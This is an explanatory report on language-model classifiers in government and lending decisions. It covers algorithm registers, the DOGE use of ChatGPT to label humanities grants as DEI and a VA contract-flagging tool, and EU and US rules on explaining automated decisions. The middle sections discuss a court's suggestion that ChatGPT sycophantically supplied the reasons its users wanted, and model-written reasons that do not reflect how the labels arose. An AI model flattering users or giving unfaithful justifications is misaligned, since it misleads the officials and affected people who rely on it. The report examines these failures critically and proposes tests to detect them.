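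Even a perfect model card could not give a benefits office the rate at which letters about evictions end up in the slow pile, because the developer has never seen the office's letters or its definition of "urgent". The office would have to write its own card for the whole classifier, with the prompt, the results of a test against caseworkers' judgments and the share of labels that change when someone rewords the instructions. It would need a new version whenever the prompt or model changed.

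### Registers of public-sector software

Several governments keep public lists of the algorithms their departments use. In the United Kingdom, public bodies fill in a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publish the result online. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a system of self-declaration. Nobody reviews or verifies the entries, and a body that fails to register a tool can still use it without any formal consequence. Any scrutiny depends on journalists and members of the public, who can read the entries and ask questions, but only about the tools listed.

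The contents of such registers vary from country to country. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) identified 23 fields. All the registers and inventories it examined named the system and the organisation responsible, and 15 gave the type of technology. Fields about how to contest a decision, or how outsiders can hold the organisation to account, were much rarer. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites Leslie and Selman's comparison of five jurisdictions, which found that none had comprehensive, court-enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

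A field for the type of technology would at least let readers search for language models, which they cannot do in the Digital Services Act database. If the benefits office registered its classifier, the woman could learn that a language model sorts incoming letters and which department is responsible. She would not learn which label it gave her letter or, from most registers, how to object.

A register's length is a poor measure of its completeness. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 edition contained a record number, according to a city spokesman quoted by City & State New York (2026). The agencies may have started using more tools or become more diligent about reporting the ones they had. In a separate review, the State Comptroller criticized the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools.

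### Whether the rules changed any decisions

These observations show what organisations did under a rule, but not what they would have done without it. The count of 18 audits from 391 employers may understate the effect of Local Law 144, because some employers may have quietly corrected or abandoned a biased tool for fear of an audit. Some platforms already accepted appeals before the Digital Services Act, so some of the millions of reversals under it might have happened anyway, and nobody knows how many.

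A small number of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Suppose software wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants in a city, 1% of them know that software was involved, and one in ten of those complains. The city receives 10 complaints. A disclosure law then halves the number of wrong rejections and doubles the share who know about the software. The city still receives 10 complaints, although the software wrongly rejects 5,000 fewer people.

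Researchers could learn more by comparing places with and without a rule. Suppose employers in New York interviewed 20% of female applicants before the law and 24% afterwards, while the share in a similar city without such a law rose from 19% to 23% over the same years. Something other than the law probably caused the increase. But the comparison fails if large employers use the same software in both cities, because a correction made for New York would help applicants elsewhere too. It also requires data on applicants from before the law, which many employers never collected.

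Disclosure rules often create the first records of the practices they cover, so researchers have no earlier data for comparison. For example, the Digital Services Act database has no entries from before September 2023, so researchers can't use it to compare moderation before and after that date.

A government could test whether publication improves decisions by introducing the duty to publish in stages. If 40 benefits offices use a language model to sort letters, it could choose 20 at random to publish their prompts, error rates and corrections a year before the others. Independent caseworkers would read 500 letters from each office, without knowing which offices had published or how the model had labelled the letters, and count the urgent ones that had gone into the slow pile. In both groups, they would have to pass on any urgent letter at once and still include it in the count.

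## Case records: two US agencies that sorted grants and contracts with language models

Lawyers uncovered one of the next two classifiers during a lawsuit, and journalists uncovered the other. Neither became public because of a disclosure rule. Both came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created in January 2025.

The better documented case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds historical research, museum exhibitions and similar work. In the first days of April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In her May 2026 *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how DOGE had chosen the grants.

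### From a project description to a cancelled grant

Outside experts, the Endowment's staff and an advisory council normally assess an application before the chairperson decides. In early 2025, executive orders directed agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology" (one order's term). The staff rated each grant's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or "N/A" (not applicable), covering all grants awarded since January 2021.

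Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the selection. Neither had ever administered grants. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and drawn up lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Once he had the staff's ratings, he gave ChatGPT the description of each grant marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", give a reason and be shorter than 120 characters.

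Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The model received only the short description from the staff's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read the grant applications either.

The plaintiffs were scholarly associations, a writers' organisation and individual grantees. According to their account, the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions. He then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. Every grant that the staff had flagged became a "Yes", whether they had rated it low or high. The merged spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants as DEI. Its "DEI Rationale" column contained either a note that the Endowment had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's reason, word for word.

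That left roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. DOGE presumed these were wasteful and cancelled them too, unless they suited the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants remained, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT meant cancellation. But about nine in ten of the unflagged grants ended as well, so by a rough estimate, a "No" would have made no difference for most grantees. A faithful explanation of the typical cancellation would have been that the grant dated from the Biden years and nobody had exempted it.

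McMahon nevertheless found that DOGE ended the 1,057 grants solely because of their supposed link to DEI. The two statements are compatible, because an official can act on one ground even though another would have led to the same result, and a court considers which one the official acted on. But the difference would matter to a grantee who hoped to save her project by showing that the label was wrong.

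### Two of ChatGPT's reasons

One of the 1,162 projects was a history called "How the City Became Plastic". According to its description, people from the plastics industry persuaded or forced city governments to rewrite building and waste codes in the industry's favour between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT labelled the project DEI. The only reason it gave was that the description highlights how the industry influenced officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes.

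This sentence summarizes the project accurately but doesn't fully explain the label, because nothing in it connects plastics with diversity, equity or inclusion. It also cannot have influenced the label, which the model generated first. After writing "Yes", the model had to add some kind of explanation, and a summary with a hashtag is a plausible one when the text contains nothing better.

The cause of the "Yes" is unknown. The description mentions "shifting power dynamics", a phrase also common in writing about inequality, which may have made the label more likely. Someone could test this by replacing the phrase with "changing circumstances" and running both versions several times, though nothing in the stated reason suggests doing so.

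The second example is a grant to a whaling museum for a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. The museum wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive, inquiry-based and impactful experience". ChatGPT's reason was that the project seeks to "create an inclusive and impactful experience", in line with DEI principles. Unlike the first reason, this one does link the project to DEI, but the link is weak because it depends on reading "inclusive" as a sign of a political programme, when here the word describes an exhibition that suits all visitors.

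This reason can be tested by deleting "inclusive" and seeing whether the label changes. If the label changed, the reason would have named a factor that affected it, but it would still be a bad reason for ending the grant. An official who reads only the spreadsheet can more easily judge whether a reason is good than whether it is faithful to how the model chose the label.

Both labels also appear to be wrong by Fox's own standard. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he testified that a grant was DEI if it was about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Neither a history of plastics in building codes nor a whale skeleton fits that definition. Fox did not include the definition in the prompt. If he had, ChatGPT might have returned fewer such labels, and anyone who later read the prompt would have known what the column was supposed to measure.

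### A requested format

The prompt specified a format, but apparently no software enforced it. The answer about plastics runs to nearly 180 characters, and enforcing the prompt's 120-character limit would have cut it off. It also contains "this description", a phrase prohibited by the fuller prompt in the plaintiffs' filing. The spreadsheet has answers in several columns, so this one may have come from a different version of the prompt, and neither court document describes how Fox collected the answers.

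Using constrained decoding to guarantee that each answer began with "Yes." or "No." would have improved little, because the answers in the record already did. But the format offered no way to say that the description was too short or the question too vague. The words "at all" in the question also set a very low threshold. Almost any humanities project relates at least slightly to some group's history or culture, and Congress had told the Endowment to support work that reflects the diversity of the country's heritage.

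The totals suggest that ChatGPT had a low threshold for flagging grants. If 400 to 460 of the 1,162 grants remained unflagged, as the numbers of cancelled and surviving grants suggest, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for more than 60% of the grants that the staff had marked "N/A". The staff were not necessarily right each time, but disagreement about most of the cases they considered clear probably means that they and ChatGPT were applying different rules.

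### Whether ChatGPT was trying to please its users

To explain the strange answers, McMahon wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. She inferred this explanation from the quality of the answers. Nobody had tested it, and her ruling did not depend on it.

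There are reasons to doubt that a tendency to please explains the odd labels. The prompt did not mention cancelling grants or indicate which answer Fox preferred, and ChatGPT seems to have answered "No" at least 400 times. The undefined term and the words "at all" could by themselves account for many of the odd labels. However, if Fox sent many descriptions in one conversation, the earlier answers were part of the input for the later ones, and a run of "Yes" answers could have made later ones more likely.

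To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could submit each of 300 descriptions to ChatGPT twice, in separate conversations, first with the original question and then with the reverse, "Is the following unrelated to DEI?" If ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the first question for 65% of the descriptions and to the second for 60%, at least 25% would have received a "Yes" to both. These contradictory answers would show a general tendency to agree.

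To test for sycophancy more directly, the researcher would add a sentence saying that the user hopes to save the grants, or that the user hopes to cancel them, and compare the labels. The researcher would also remove "at all" in a separate version to measure the effect of those two words. These tests would require the model that Fox used in March 2025, since results from a current model would be weak evidence about his.

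### The chairman who did not know

Michael McDonald, the Endowment's acting chairman, received the merged lists without learning where the reasons had come from. He testified that he did not know about the use of ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. The plaintiffs say nobody else at the Endowment knew either.

McDonald could still see that some of the reasons were poor. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the "DEI Rationale" itself showed that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it. ChatGPT had flagged a plan to digitise flap books, old anatomical books with parts that lift up, for promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald this reason during his deposition, he said that it mischaracterised the grant.

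The written reasons helped a reviewer somewhat, even though they did not reveal how the model had reached its labels. He could see from the reason how thin the connection to the flap books was, whereas he would have learned from a bare "Yes" only that somebody saw a connection. The participants who caught more errors when an assistant's explanation contradicted itself had a similar advantage, but a well-written reason for an equally bad label would have been harder to reject.

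McDonald spotted the errors but had no power to correct them. In the same email he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation. McDonald later claimed to have been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and McMahon did not accept the claim. DOGE had typed McDonald's name on the cancellation letters.

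Fox, who did have the power, called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". This would have been a reasonable defence if he had then checked them, since a reviewer can make the system more accurate only by rejecting wrong labels. But neither he nor the government's lawyers could point to a single grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and let the grant continue.

### How the record reached the court

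The Endowment's standard termination letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that the Endowment was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so grantees could not have known from it that there was a label to dispute.

When the grantees sued, the government had to produce the administrative record, the file on which an agency based its decision. It produced 27 documents, all from the Endowment. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, gives the number as 23.) None of the documents named the criteria for choosing grants or the people who had applied them, or mentioned keyword searches or AI.

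The plaintiffs objected under the "whole record" rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make decisions, lets people ask a court to set aside an agency's action as arbitrary. The court must judge the action by the agency's reasons at the time and cannot accept a justification that the agency's lawyers thought of afterwards, so it needs to see what the decision-makers had in front of them. McMahon defined the whole record as "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers".

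The word "indirectly" matters for a classifier because an official may never see the prompt or the model's raw answers, only a list that someone else made from them. If the file contained only the list, a court could not find out how a grant got onto it. The rule therefore also covers the material used to make the list, including material from outside the agency that formally made the decision.

In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question the officials involved. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it withheld another 96, claiming legal privilege, until she ordered their release in February. The new material included the spreadsheet with Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched its files in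 good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

The extra documents helped the plaintiffs show that DOGE had acted without authority. In July 2025, when the judge knew nothing about the use of ChatGPT and little about DOGE's part in the decisions, she already thought that the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech, but she did not think they had shown that they were likely to win the claim about DOGE's authority. They won that claim in 2026, after emails and testimony had shown who made the decisions. While the final motions were pending, the plaintiffs also added claims of unequal treatment. The writers' organisation and its fellow plaintiffs based theirs partly on the keyword searches and the use of AI.

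The important evidence on the question of authority was McDonald's concession that the decision belonged to DOGE and Cavanaugh's admission that he and Fox had overruled McDonald. ChatGPT's answers helped show the grounds on which the grants had ended, and nobody needed to know how the model had arrived at those answers.

The rule is limited because a court can order an agency to hand over only what exists. Fox had kept the descriptions and answers together in a spreadsheet, with one row for each grant. If he had typed his questions into a chat window and copied out only "Yes" or "No", the same order would have produced far less. An audit trail is meant to preserve such material regardless of how the person doing the work keeps records.

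The process was also slow. The documents arrived nine months after the cancellations, and the ruling came four months after that. Several grantees had taken leave from their jobs for fixed periods that the grants were supposed to cover.

### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, the first of which was freedom of speech. The Endowment's grants fund work by private scholars and institutions, so the work is their speech, not the government's. The government need not fund every project, but it may not revoke a grant because it dislikes the view the work expresses. She called the case a "textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination.

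The second ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises the ruling, the government had sorted grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics without a rational connection to any legitimate interest. The third was lack of authority, because Congress gave decisions about these grants to the Endowment's chairperson and gave DOGE no power over them.

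None of these grounds concerns the model's opacity. An explicable classifier can also apply a forbidden rule. If Fox had used a scorecard that gave one point for any mention of women and one for any mention of a religious minority, and had cancelled every grant that scored at least one point, anyone could have checked the totals by hand. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful, and probably easier to prove unlawful.

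The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had also defended some of the labels in his own words, testifying that a film about the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalised female voices.

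The court avoided the problem of unfaithful explanations by treating ChatGPT's stated reasons as the government's, because officials had put them in the "DEI Rationale" column and acted on them. Those reasons are poor evidence of what happened inside ChatGPT, but the court did not need them for that. Fox's testimony explained why he was content to end the film's grant, whatever had led the model to answer "Yes".

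The same approach would have worked less well if the bias had been hidden. The plaintiffs observed that ChatGPT never gave a project's connection with white, male or heterosexual people as its reason for a "Yes", but this covers only the stated reasons. Finding out whether ChatGPT treated groups differently would have required a swap test like the one with names on CVs. Nobody had to run one in this case because the officials had been so open about their criteria.

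McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order does not require immediate payment. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the court had not ruled by the end of August.

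(The scholarly associations have an appeal of their own before the same court. According to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, it concerns the closure of offices and programmes at the Endowment. They filed it in August 2025, long before the final ruling on the grants.)

The Second Circuit could reverse the decision without questioning the account of how DOGE chose the grants, because the government's main procedural argument is that the dispute is really about contracts and belongs in a different court, which handles claims for money against the United States. Many of the facts in that account come from the officials' own emails and testimony, and the government admitted several, including ChatGPT's answers.

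### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The second classifier sorted contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, described it in June 2025 in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who worked for DOGE for about two months, wrote a program that sent contracts to a language model and asked it to label as "munchable" those the department could do without.

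The prompt was longer than Fox's and contained actual criteria. It included instructions to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark those whose work the department's own employees could easily do. But it left the key terms undefined, and a contract does not usually contain the facts needed to apply them. A contract for maintaining laboratory equipment, for example, will list the equipment and the price, but not whether the hospital employs anyone who could repair it or what happens to patients if the equipment stops working.

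The program also sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, roughly 1,600 words. Contracts often open with forms, addresses and standard clauses, and the description of the work may come much later. The model had to return a label even if the excerpt left out that description.

The most obvious errors were in the contract values. The program used the model to find the value of each contract, and according to ProPublica, the model put more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A simple check for repeated values would have caught the mistake, since a thousand different contracts are unlikely to have the same price. The program could also have looked up the values in a database the government publishes.

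The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. ProPublica identified about two dozen that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It could not establish how many cancellations resulted from the label. The department was cutting hundreds of contracts at the time, and some of the marked contracts might have ended anyway.

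Lavingia acknowledged that the program had made mistakes. He said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output, and that other people would vet the list. The department defended the work as a sensible way to review its contracts.

These replies have some merit, since a rough first list can be useful if the people who check it know the contracts and have time to read them. At one hour each, 2,000 contracts would take one person about a year. Reviewers also need correct information. If a small contract is wrongly listed at $34 million, a reviewer may well look at it first or judge it more harshly. Vetting the flagged contracts also does not reveal which ones the tool missed.

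Fox made much the same defence when he described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, but it failed because the lawsuit produced evidence of what he did next. There is no comparable evidence for the contracts, so the public record does not show whether the vetting was careful or a formality.

| | Humanities grants | Veterans Affairs contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | A short project description | The first 10,000 characters of the contract |
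| Label | "Yes" or "No" to a link with DEI | "Munchable" or not |
| What the prompt left undefined | DEI | Key terms in the criteria for sparing a contract |
| How outsiders found out | A court order and testimony | Code and prompts that journalists examined |
| Evidence of human checking | No known case of Fox rejecting a "Yes" | Assurances from the developer and the department |
| Known result | More than 1,400 grants cancelled, flagged or not | More than 2,000 contracts flagged, about two dozen known to be cancelled |

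The criticisms outsiders could make depended on the material they had. ProPublica published the prompts with comments and showed the code to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, who all found it flawed. A critic who has the code can point to the line that cuts off the text of each contract. Without knowing how the model works internally, she can see that it cannot take account of page 40 if it receives only the first few pages. She can also predict that the fault will affect every long contract, including ones she has never seen.

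The grants record contains little about the software but a great deal about individual decisions, so a historian can look up her own project and read what ChatGPT wrote about it. A contractor who has only the Veterans Affairs code can work out how the tool would have treated a contract like hers, but not what anyone did with the result. An organisation that wanted to let people criticise both the software and individual decisions would have to keep the code and prompt for each version together with the record of each decision.

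### What two exposed cases leave open

Neither case can show how often language model classifiers go wrong. Lawyers and journalists investigate where they suspect harm, and a system that sorts letters competently gives them no reason to look. The number of scandals is also a poor guide to how many agencies have badly built classifiers. The public would hear of about two if 10 agencies had them and each had a 20% chance of exposure, or if 200 agencies had them and each had a 1% chance.

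The two cases are also closer to one observation than to two, because the same unit produced both in the same year, under pressure to find cuts quickly, with people who were new to the subject. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE's general approach was to act fast so that government employees could not stall. There is no reason to expect the same mistakes from a benefits office that spends six months testing a classifier against its caseworkers' judgments, though it may make others.

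It is also unclear how much of the harm came from using a language model. Fox's keyword searches picked out a book on activism around HIV in prisons and a virtual tour of ancient Native American sites without ChatGPT. The Endowment's staff rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" for DEI, and DOGE also cancelled that grant. Nobody has compared the model's errors with those a keyword list or a hurried human reader would have made on the same descriptions. The model did make it easy to produce over a thousand written reasons, which made it look as if each grant on the list had been reviewed individually.

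The cases show that certain failures can happen outside a laboratory. Officials acted on an undefined label, a model gave reasons that did not support its answers, and a person with formal responsibility lent his name to decisions he could neither explain nor stop. To learn how common such failures are, a researcher would have to choose systems without knowing how they had turned out. She could draw 50 language model classifiers at random from a public register, get each one's prompt and a month of its records, and have people who know the work reread a sample of the cases. The result would cover only the systems that agencies had registered, and DOGE's two might not have been among them.

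## Statutes and court rulings on the reasons owed for a decision

The humanities grantees saw the prompt and ChatGPT's answers only because they sued. The European Union's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision directly from the organisation responsible. In a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled much of what this explanation must contain.

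### A phone contract in Vienna

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The company later sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

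An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city authorities in Vienna, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had added nothing to its explanation. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert listed the data about CK, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

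The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The GDPR also gives them a right to contest the decision, and the court reasoned that they cannot exercise this right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

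The judges held that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. They also held that a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. They suggested that a national court could accept a simpler explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that two more years at the same address would have led to a different result.

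CK had received a short, readable account of a calculation, but apparently not of the one that led to her refusal. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the two. She noticed the problem only because the company had sent her a very good score, which contradicted the refusal. A mediocre score would have given her no reason to doubt the account.

The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. This helps where secrecy is the obstacle, but a judge who received all of a language model's weights would still not understand how it reached a decision.

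### When the label is the decision

The right to this explanation applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can try to avoid explaining a decision by saying that its software only advises. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, limits this defence.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights, and it said that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court found, however, that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself a decision under the GDPR. Otherwise nobody would owe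 OQ a meaningful explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

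Whether a classifier's label plays a determining role in a decision is partly a question of fact, which an audit trail can help settle. Suppose a bank's log records that its loan officers refused 97% of the 1,000 applicants whom a model had labelled "high risk". The officers may have followed the label, or they may have reached the same decisions independently. The bank could remove the labels from 200 similar files and have officers decide them again. If they refused only 60%, the label would seem to account for many of the original refusals.

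The benefits office would find it hard to claim that a caseworker had decided to make the woman wait, because no caseworker opened her letter for three weeks. But the label was not a refusal, so a court would also have to accept that putting a letter in the slow pile affects someone as significantly as refusing a loan does. The loss of a home is a strong argument that it does, although neither ruling concerned software that only sets the order in which people read letters.

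### A loan file marked "high risk"

A bank might send each loan applicant's form, bank statements and employer's letter to a language model, with a prompt that gives the bank's lending criteria and asks for "low risk", "medium risk" or "high risk". Suppose the model returns "high risk" for one applicant and the software automatically rejects her application. She then asks for the explanation she is owed under the two rulings.

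| What she asks | What the bank can tell her | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Did software make the decision? | Yes, and how the label led to a refusal | System description and log |
| Which of her data did it use? | Everything the model received, but not which parts affected the label | Logged input |
| Which criteria did it apply? | The criteria in the prompt, but not whether the model followed them | Logged prompt |
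| What would have changed the result? | Some changes that would have been enough | Tests on altered copies of her file |
| How much did each item count? | Rough estimates at best | Tests that delete parts of the file |
| Why "high" and not "medium"? | How close the two labels were, but not the reason | Logged probabilities |

The label "high risk" by itself explains almost nothing to the person the bank assessed, since it only restates the result. The system description explains the procedure, and the log records the person's data and the version of the criteria that the bank used on the day of the decision.

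The fourth row is the most promising, because the CJEU mentioned this kind of explanation. The bank could raise her monthly income from €1,900 to €2,300 in every document and run the file 20 times. If the label became "medium risk" each time, the bank could truthfully tell her that this income would have been enough. The bank should not ask the model which change would have been enough, because models did this poorly in the experiment by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues.

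A bank may truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have changed the label, but this answer can leave out a lot. Paying off a small debt or having a different surname might also have changed it, and a bank that tests only income won't find this out. A fair procedure would set in advance which changes the bank tests for every refused applicant, including some that should make no difference, such as a different surname.

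The second row raises a problem that a scorecard doesn't have, because her bank statements may show a donation to a church or regular payments to a clinic. With narrow exceptions, the GDPR forbids basing an automated decision on data about religion or health. The bank cannot show from the weights that the model ignored the donation, but it can remove such lines before sending the file. It could then use the logged input to prove that the model never received those lines, though other details might still hint at her religion.

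The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, might advise the bank not to build this system. *Task 3*, part of the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions, says that standards for justifying loan decisions largely dictate fully transparent systems. It also recommends readable models wherever an organisation processes social or demographic data. It permits black boxes if the organisation has considered the risks and has additional tools that give people meaningful information about the reasons for a result, but it warns that these tools never give a full picture. It asks the organisation to record why it chose such a model and to document every later update.

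### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Most of the duties relevant here apply to "high-risk" systems, a term that refers to what a system is used for, not to the label on a loan file. One group of high-risk systems covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The other covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

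| Article | Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes into use, and keep it up to date | Provider |
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions on its purpose, accuracy, limits and logs, and on how to interpret its output | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
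| 26 | Follow the instructions, appoint competent human overseers, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them | Deployer |
| 86 | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer |

The applicant gets only a notice under Article 26 and an explanation under Article 86. The documentation and instructions go to authorities and deployers, and these articles do not entitle her to read the log.

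Article 12 requires less than the record described in the section on audit trails. It requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A bank might log the time and label of each request, leave out the prompt and the probabilities, and argue that it had complied.

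Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, points out that the article covers decisions a person makes on the basis of the system's output. If a loan officer had refused the applicant, the bank could answer that a language model had labelled her file "high risk", and that the officer had relied on this label and on her existing debts. The article's wording does not clearly require the bank to explain why the model chose the label. But if the officer had relied on the label alone, it would be the main element of the decision, and a court might well want a fuller explanation of it.

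The bank would probably count as the provider as well as the deployer, because it uses a prompt to put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use. It would then have to write technical documentation for a system whose central component it cannot inspect. The Act obliges the model's supplier to assist with information and technical access, unless the supplier has ruled out high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine. It also made some duties lighter. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees may now use simplified documentation if they stay within certain financial limits.

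The benefits office may not have these duties, because Annex III covers software that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits, and the office's classifier only sorts letters. The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its introductory text gives the classification of incoming documents as an example. The exemption does not apply to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their health or economic situation. The woman's lawyer could argue that the model profiles her when it uses her letter to assess whether she is about to lose her home, and the office would reply that the model evaluates only the letter.

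### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments, which took effect a few days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. The delay applies to every article in the table except Article 86.

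Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, which reproduces the provision, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

The bank could also rely on a second provision. As amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts older systems from Article 86. A bank that introduced its classifier in November 2027 could run it for years without coming under the Act. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

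It is unclear what counts as a significant change when the design consists largely of a prompt and a rented model. Replacing the model would surely qualify. Rewording one sentence of the prompt may look trivial to a lawyer, yet it can change many labels. The office or bank could better judge whether a change is significant by rerunning old files and counting how many labels differ.

For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR. The European Union's amending regulation leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from limited exceptions for purposes such as detecting bias.

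Technical standards are supposed to fill in details like the contents of a log. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard published in the EU's Official Journal. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

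No harmonised standard on logging therefore existed at that point. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, and completing it would not by itself create the presumption. According to Legal 500, the December 2027 date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to decide for themselves what to log.

### Credit and employment rules in the United States

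Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and expressly rules out telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling her only that a model labelled her high risk would presumably be insufficient for the same reason.

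The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered and must not leave out a principal one. One acceptable method it gives for finding them in a points-based system is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 20 points for income, 12 for time in their job and 19 for payment history, and the applicant has 8, 5 and 18. She falls short by 12, 7 and 1, so the lender would give her income and time in the job as its reasons.

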